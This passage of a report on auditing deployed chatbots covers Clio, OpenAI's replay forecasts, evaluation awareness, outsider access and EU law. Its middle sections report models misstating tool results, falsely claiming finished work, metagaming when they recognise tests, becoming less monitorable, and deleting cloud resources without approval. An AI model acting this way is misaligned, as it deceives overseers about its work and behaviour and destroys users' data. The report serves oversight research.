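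The same rule can hide the experience of a small community. Its members' conversations either form groups too small to keep or join larger groups dominated by other people's experiences. Taking a larger sample or sampling the community more heavily helps. The rule limits simple counts less. Sharma and colleagues could report severe problems at rates below one in 1,000 because they rated each conversation before grouping any.

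The protections seem to remove most private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a Claude-based checker found details that could identify a person or a small organisation in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. It found none in the final group descriptions. The checker classified about 98% of a separate set of test cases correctly.

A test like this can't guarantee that nothing will leak. *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative with a formal privacy guarantee, which Clio lacks. It uses *differential privacy*, which adds enough randomness to make the published results almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. But the randomness that hides one person also makes the figures for a group of ten less accurate, so small groups would remain hard to study.

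For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, so it can investigate some small groups that never appear in its public reports. A few authorised employees can also trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for similar search-engine keywords. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to belong to a coordinated spam operation.

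### Who is missing, and who can check

Clio's published results cover individuals on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai. They leave out customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, so they miss products such as bank help desks and tutoring sites that add their own system prompts. A low rate of some problem on Claude.ai is weak evidence about those products. The thumbs-up data that Sharma and colleagues used for the trend is even more selective, because it includes only people who chose to rate an answer. The researchers used it because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations sooner.

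Outsiders can check the methods better than the results. Anthropic has published Clio's prompts, the list of values and the instructions for rating harm to users' judgement, so other researchers can apply them to public conversations or to another company's product. But they can't draw a new sample of Claude.ai conversations to see whether they get 0.076%. They also can't tell which analyses a company ran and chose not to publish. Anthropic has published some unflattering results, including the rise in problems around two major releases, but that doesn't show that it publishes all of them.

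In 2026, Anthropic let outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, run their own studies of its logs. Each group used a tool called Anthropic Insights to analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups chose their own questions, which reduces the company's influence over what gets studied. But the conversations again came only from consumer plans, and Anthropic reports that its legal and privacy teams reviewed each study's final settings before it ran.

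## Can replaying old conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

A developer can't use logs of a new model's conversations to decide whether to release it, because those logs exist only after people have started using the model. To estimate its behaviour earlier, OpenAI has the new model write the next reply in conversations that people had with an existing model, a method it calls *Deployment Simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

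### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the consultant has sent the current model four messages about her raise, and OpenAI's software happens to pick the third. It discards everything after that message and passes the rest of the conversation to the *candidate*, the model that OpenAI may release. The full procedure has six steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations.
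2. Software cuts each conversation just after the chosen message.
3. The candidate writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each one, and record the share of replies that the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
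6. After the release, they run the same graders on the model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step can show that the forecast was wrong. A score on an ordinary safety test can't be checked this way, because it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter a problem.

However, the check can't detect errors that the grader makes in both the replay and the real traffic. If the grader misses half of all cases in both, the forecast can match the outcome perfectly while both are half the true rate. A good match therefore shows only that replay can predict the grader's results.

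Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the replies, and for these nine it also read the candidate's reasoning. Most of the behaviours are rare, with rates in GPT-5.4's real traffic ranging from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

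### How good the forecasts were

The team made its GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and also tried the method on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. It compared replay with two simpler approaches. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The other assumes that every rate will stay the same as in the previous model.

Replay's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of large changes. The challenging prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay was correct in 4 out of 4 cases and the challenging prompts in 2 out of 4.

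Three of the challenging prompts' six errors involved extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism, so those prompts could only predict no change. Excluding extremism narrows replay's lead to 9 out of 10 correct, against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts. When small changes count too, replay scores 20 out of 27 and the challenging prompts score 16.

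A developer also doesn't know beforehand which rates will change a lot. Eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were at least 1.5 times higher or lower than GPT-5.2's real rate, and only five of those eight had the direction of the change right. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
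| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the browser tool to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched the web. It was forecast to almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate.

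Typical errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is limited evidence that replaying conversations helps, because behaviours that are common in one model are usually common in the next. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, while GPT-5.2's rates have a correlation of about 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

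The formal comparison agrees. The team scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the forecast is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

For 11 of the 20 behaviours, replay had a lower penalty than assuming no change. However, its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that replay is better overall.

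The result isn't strong evidence that replay is worse either, because it depends largely on three behaviours. Replay did much worse than assuming no change on untrue facts and calculator hacking, but it did better on tool results by almost as much as it did worse on untrue facts. Williams and colleagues point out that replay was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. But splitting the behaviours this way favours replay, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the rate changed a lot.

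The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, by its account just before GPT-5.4's release. On 20 April, before looking at the outcomes, it replaced them with forecasts from an improved version of its software. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two mistakes. One had put GPT-5.2's rate of untrue facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was.

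| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First set, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised set, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

So the first set didn't clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and say nobody should treat the final result against the challenging prompts as confirmed.

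They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, and their audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample. The prediction assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times.

The main evidence for that assumption is that the same audit, run on a replay of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

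### Why the replay environment mattered most

A replay can go wrong because people's conversations change after the release, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Here the conversations and the model are both the right ones, so any gap between the replay and the real rate must come from the environment (apart from chance). The full error is then a product of two ratios:

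forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

Suppose the forecast from older conversations is 10 per 100,000, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 15. The replay environment raised the estimate by a third, from 15 to 20, and using older conversations halved it, from 20 to 10. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast at two thirds of the real rate.

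For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Since the calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from the product's, a problem it says it has since fixed. This is consistent with the gaps between the API and chat products described earlier. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to this difference because it involves a tool.

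The change in conversations mattered less, perhaps because people's habits had little time to change. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 measurements began on 12 March. People would make new requests of a model that could do something quite new, and these results don't show how well replay would predict that model's behaviour.

The rate of a behaviour also changes while a model is deployed. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more between weeks of one deployment than it did from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may have caused some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the latest conversations, which they didn't do in their main test.

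OpenAI now uses the method before releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two replays of the same GPT-5.5 conversations, one with GPT-5.5 and one with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so that errors in the environment mostly cancel. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that false claims of finished work would fall by about 30%. It found these and two other changes significant at the 10% level, but it didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and among 20 behaviours about two would pass that test by chance.

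When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. People can use a forecast to hold a developer to account only if the developer keeps a way to check it, and OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its software too much.

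### When a model recognises a test

Another reason to replay real conversations is that models often recognise ordinary tests. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that it is probably being tested. If it then behaves differently, the test doesn't measure how it behaves with users.

Let a be the share of conversations that the model takes for tests, t its rate of misbehaviour in those, and u its rate in all others. The rate an auditor measures is

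a × t + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it thinks are tests and 2% of the rest. If it recognises 99% of an auditor's questions as tests, the auditor measures a misbehaviour rate of 0.12%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 1.9% of real conversations, sixteen times the rate the auditor measured. An audit can also overestimate misbehaviour, since a model that believes it is in a toy environment may be more careless than with a real user.

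Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test or real use. They also searched the tested model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the answer.

| Conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
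|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing unintended goals) | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

Replay comes close to production traffic because everything before the last reply is a real conversation. The ordinary tests were easy to spot because they included exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the columns on its reasoning are better evidence that awareness could affect its answers.

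The comparison probably overstates what replay adds to OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI notes that many of its existing tests also use production prompts and don't have this problem. Realistic conversations don't guarantee an accurate forecast, as the calculator hacking error shows.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the model might also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement.

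The problem seems to be growing. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned evaluation awareness in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra less useful. But OpenAI's replays of GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no metagaming.

Replay has a weakness here because several of its graders depend on the model's reasoning. For example, the grader for untrue facts looks for reasoning in which the model indicates that a statement is false. OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that the model's *monitorability* has decreased, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect the model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. If a model's reasoning reveals less, the grader will flag fewer cases in both the replay and production traffic, and the forecast will look accurate even though both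 rates are too low.

### What a single new reply leaves out

The replay stops after the candidate model writes one reply. If that reply advises the consultant to threaten to resign, the grader can judge the advice but can't learn whether she would have objected or asked for help writing the letter.

The sample includes long conversations, but the old model wrote the earlier replies in them. Suppose a candidate starts to reinforce a user's delusions after several calm turns, as GPT-4o did in the ChatGPT tests described earlier, but the old model doesn't. In a replay that starts at turn 15, the candidate would continue from fourteen calm replies and might never start reinforcing the delusions.

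OpenAI has some evidence that using another model's earlier replies matters little for the behaviours it tracks. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve its estimates. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, which include its earlier replies, instead of GPT-5.2's changed no rate by more than about 2.5 times. But the two models are closely related, and the graders judge only the last reply, so they could miss harm that builds up gradually.

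Williams and colleagues don't discuss memory, so it isn't clear whether the candidate received the notes and summaries that ChatGPT would have added. If it didn't, the forecasts describe an assistant that had less information about its users than the real one does.

The sample also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, Enterprise accounts, everything that goes through the API, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team published only one overall rate per behaviour, so outsiders can't check the forecasts for smaller groups of users.

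Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. Web pages change between the original conversation and the replay. A coding assistant may also edit files or send requests over a network, so giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses.

The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real continuation of each session from a pair, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50%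 expected from guessing.

The researchers had refined the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might be harder to fool. In the later test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time.

The coding replays have had one success, predicting that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, monitoring of its staff's real sessions showed increases of similar size. In one of those sessions, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it ran the clean-up on three others. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction wasn't based purely on an older model's use.

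Replay also can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. For anything rarer, a developer needs the forecasting and search methods described earlier.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and replaced the last reply with one from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. The rates of behaviours in the new replies differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a behaviour, and was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

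Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the team hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the test to five OpenAI models and shows that old conversations can reveal a new model's faults. WildChat conversations, which took place before GPT-5.1 existed, provoked calculator hacking in that model about as often as real use did.

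WildChat did much worse on six behaviours that mostly involve tools or longer tasks. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six behaviours than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for the eight misaligned behaviours, which include all six, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. The finding that WildChat did worse on these six is more reliable than the 37-times figure.

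The public version also allows comparisons between companies, which can't see each other's logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool described earlier, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97).

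It isn't clear what the agreement means. WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests, while Petri is meant to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to misbehave, or that common faults such as invented facts may drive Petri's overall scores too. They also warn that a judge model from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, ranked the models in nearly the same order, but it is also an OpenAI model.

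An outsider's error could exceed a factor of 2.44. OpenAI replayed the WildChat conversations with the same safety layers as in its product, whereas an outsider would have to use the API or enter the prompts into the chat interface. The check against real rates also covers only OpenAI's models. WildChat's users were talking to older OpenAI models, so their conversations may suit OpenAI's products best.

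No group outside OpenAI seems to have replicated the forecasts, and a full replication would need a developer's private logs. Williams and colleagues have asked other AI companies to measure how well public conversations, such as those in WildChat, predict their models' behaviour. The results would show whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of Claude or Gemini as well as it does that of GPT.

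## What can outsiders examine, and who grants them access?

Only OpenAI can repeat its replay study in full, because only OpenAI has the conversations. Outsiders need other ways to find out what answers users receive, and the table compares the six main ones.

| Route | What it shows | Who or what is missing | Main cost | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | The effect of an invented profile or history | Real users and their memory | Little through the API, much time in the chat product | The provider |
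| Volunteers, often with a browser extension | Answers to set questions in real accounts | People who won't let researchers into their account or use only the phone app | Recruitment and pay | The provider |
| Donated chat histories | Past conversations and saved notes | People who don't want to share them | Recruitment and data protection | Donors, and partly the provider |
| Public datasets | Real requests, mostly to older models | Memory, private matters, newer uses | Almost nothing | Nobody, once copies exist |
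| Access from the developer | Totals from recent production traffic | Business customers and small groups | Months of joint work | The developer |
| Access compelled by law | Whatever data the law covers | Services and functions outside the law | Applications and waiting | Regulators and courts |

Audit methods that show more of people's real use generally give the auditor less control. With a sock puppet account, the auditor chooses every word of the context but has to guess what real contexts look like. A chat history donated by a user has a real context, but nobody asked the same question from a second account, so the auditor has nothing to compare the answer with.

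### Simulated users and the provider's rules

Sock puppets are easy to run through the API but much slower in the chat product, because providers limit how many messages an account can send and try to block automated browsing. The Stanford team that compared the two had to shorten its benchmarks because the chat tests were slow. An auditor could go faster with more accounts, but the provider may close them all for breaking its terms of service.

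In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two *safe harbours* to protect good-faith research on AI systems. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing their findings. Under the technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts. The technical promise probably matters more for audits of ordinary answers, since losing an account ends a study even if nobody sues.

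One objection is that people who misuse a model could claim to be researchers. A company could ask researchers to register their accounts first, but it could then treat those accounts better than others, and the results might not apply to other users. If a university kept the register and revealed a name only after a suspension, the company couldn't single out the auditors so easily.

### Volunteers

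Auditors who use real accounts don't have to guess at contexts, but participants get tired. Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid their 800 participants $12 an hour to copy the questions and answers by hand. In pilot tests people dropped out of longer surveys, so the researchers limited the survey to 13 questions. They put their 514 general-knowledge questions only to simulated users because of the cost. At 13 questions per person, getting 400 real users' answers to each of the 514 questions would take nearly 16,000 people.

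A browser extension can do the copying. CITP's election audits used one to repeat every question, which few people would have the patience to do by hand. But volunteers have to trust the researchers with access to their account, and a company can object even when its users have agreed. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts through volunteers' browsers, and said their extension broke its terms.

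### Donated chat histories

To donate their data, a user asks the company for a copy, downloads the file and passes it to researchers, ideally after removing anything they want to keep private. European data protection law gives people a right to this copy, normally free and within a month. A company can still make exports awkward, but it can't lawfully refuse them to people in Europe simply because it dislikes the research.

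The file contains answers the person really received, so the auditor doesn't have to imitate the product. It can also show details most users never look at, such as when ChatGPT wrote a note about them. But it doesn't contain everything the model received. For example, the product's system prompt may be missing. The auditor also can't ask the old model for a second answer to measure how much its answers vary by chance.

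Analysis has become cheap. Garimella used coding assistants to label over 12,000 saved notes in a few hours, for less than $10 in API fees. He says that a few years ago, hiring people to do this would have taken weeks or months. He still regards trained human annotators as the standard for a finished study. Most of the cost now comes from finding donors and protecting the data they share.

### How people who share differ from everyone else

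Even a very large collection of donations can give the wrong rate if willingness to donate depends on what the conversations contain. Let p be the share of users who have discussed a mental health crisis with a chatbot, d₁ the share of those users who would donate their history, and d₀ the share of other users who would. Among donors, the share who have discussed a crisis is

p × d₁ / [p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀]

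Suppose 10% of users have discussed a crisis, and 2% of them would donate their conversations, compared with 5% of other users. Only about 4% of donors will have discussed a crisis, which is less than half the true rate. Recruiting more donors in the same way will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

Nobody outside the companies can measure d₁ and d₀ directly, because that requires data on people who didn't donate. Comparing samples at least shows that recruitment matters. The share of users with notes saved in ChatGPT's memory was 81% in Dash and colleagues' sample, at most 64% in Garimella's and 60% in Wang, Ho and Koyejo's. The samples come from different countries and dates, so donation doesn't explain the whole difference. But an auditor with only one sample would estimate quite a different number of users whom memory could affect, depending on which sample it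 was.

Public datasets have a similar problem. People contributed to WildChat by using a free chatbot whose operators asked for permission to publish the conversations, which gave people a reason to discuss private matters, such as a divorce, elsewhere. The chatbot also reached OpenAI's models through the API, so it answered without ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the public dataset WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use. The outside researchers whom Anthropic let study its logs first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the labels with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. A grader tested only on public conversations may therefore fail on the private ones that matter more.

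### Studying a developer's logs without reading them

The outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?", and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. The researchers received only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each, and never saw the conversations themselves.

With this kind of access, the Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved people delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. Early results from Oxford link Claude's behaviour to the user's. For example, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These differences between conversations don't show who influenced whom. Claude may have been warm because the user was already friendly.

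According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the groups' work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but it couldn't block a finding for being unflattering. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. The results are also public in the form the groups received them.

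The choice of groups was less independent, since Anthropic picked organisations it already knew and trusted. It also paid for the analysis, and describes the work as slow and resource-intensive. The partnerships began in February 2026, and Anthropic published the first results in August. It hasn't yet decided how far it can expand the programme.

The data also can't support strong claims about how often Claude misbehaves. If a question requires Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will find one. In an example Anthropic invented, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might conclude that someone dislikes it because they asked for a book recommendation. The descriptions can also exaggerate, for example by calling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic also warns that its published accuracy figures don't apply to judgements about the model's behaviour.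 It recommends using fixed categories to estimate rates and the free-form groups to understand what those categories contain.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, both companies had begun giving evaluators access, on different terms.

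Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. METR followed on 15 October. Six of its staff now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

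METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs permission to publish.

Even METR may not examine customer data, which would ordinarily include users' conversations. It also may not examine legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that staff can otherwise talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. METR's study of Claude Code conversations is part of the separate log programme and uses only totals.

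OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the firms may see, which includes saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The list doesn't mention users' conversations, and the first assessments cover models during training and internal use.

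In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He quotes Apollo's terms, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it may remove confidential evidence that supports a finding. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

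The work published so far reflects the same priorities. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. It also lists a three-week attempt to find weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. The evaluators with the deepest access are studying serious risks, but they aren't checking whether two users get equally good answers. Studying those risks may not require anyone's private chats.

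### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection is strong, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Removing names isn't enough, because a city, an employer and a spouse's first name may each be harmless but can identify someone together. Of the 577 people in Garimella's collection with at least three saved notes, a model classified 83% as being at medium risk of re-identification from their combined notes, and 13 people as being at high risk. Garimella can't redistribute the donated data, so other researchers have to test his published method on histories they collect themselves.

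Anthropic analyses conversations on its own servers and releases only totals. It gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results of the three studies. They identified nobody, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project from the category's distinctive wording.

Anthropic plans to respond by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a category, which will protect people better but also hide more small groups.

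Totals also make mistakes harder to find. Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions, but the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check. A partial solution would be to mix invented conversations with known answers into the sample and report how often Claude labels them correctly. Another would be to let a few vetted outsiders read a small random sample in a secure room, as some statistical agencies do with tax or health records. This would be a much better check on Claude's labels, but users would have to accept that a stranger might read what they wrote.

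Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest that developers share user profiles instead of conversations. A developer could publish anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones with the same overall distribution as its real users', and explain how its personalisation works. Researchers could then test any question without recruiting anyone. The profiles would have to be more realistic than the invented ones in that study, and researchers can check them against the study's published answers from real accounts.

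Trade secrets are a bigger problem for the embedded evaluators. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. This is less of a problem for an audit of differences between users, because the auditor doesn't need the model's architecture or weights, but mainly answers, contexts and some account of memory and routing. A system prompt may be commercially sensitive, but the developer could run the auditor's questions with the prompt in place without revealing it.

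### What the law can compel

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms, is the best prospect for forcing companies to give outsiders access. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot to fall under the law's strictest rules, as the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 researchers can't yet use the new right to request data.

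*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of access under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or elections, and to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Article 40(12) covers more researchers, including those at non-profits, but only for data publicly accessible on the service. That excludes private conversations, so Article 40(12) will probably be of little use for studying how answers vary.

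It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission classified it as a search engine because it can search the web, a function that OpenAI said had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service, which suggests that the law might cover only ChatGPT's search function. But OpenAI also has to assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function could count as one. The Commission says it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

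The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already has vetted access under the law to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A company can ask a regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose another way to provide the data.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to models as well as services. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives independent researchers no similar powers. An evaluation through an API could also miss the hidden instructions and memory that shape what people see in the product. Mondaq's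 *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes that the two laws' duties don't fully correspond.

### Which rules concern differences between users

New York City's law on automated hiring tools has the most explicit test for differences between groups. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It covers the people a tool evaluates, so it wouldn't apply when a job seeker asks ChatGPT for advice and gets a worse answer because of her name.

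California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators helped assess them. The act was not designed to detect differences in how an assistant treats its users, such as poorer medical answers for people who write in a second language.

The Digital Services Act comes closer for ordinary chatbot users. Its list of systemic risks includes harm to fundamental rights, which could cover unequal treatment. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* explains that OpenAI will need a yearly outside audit, and that services with recommender systems must offer an option that doesn't use profiling. If regulators decide that this rule applies to recommendations shaped by memory, auditors could compare answers with and without profiling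 in the same account. But none of these laws specifically requires a developer to measure how much its answers to the same question differ between users. OpenAI will make the first assessment of ChatGPT's risks itself, and it could give such differences little attention or leave them out.
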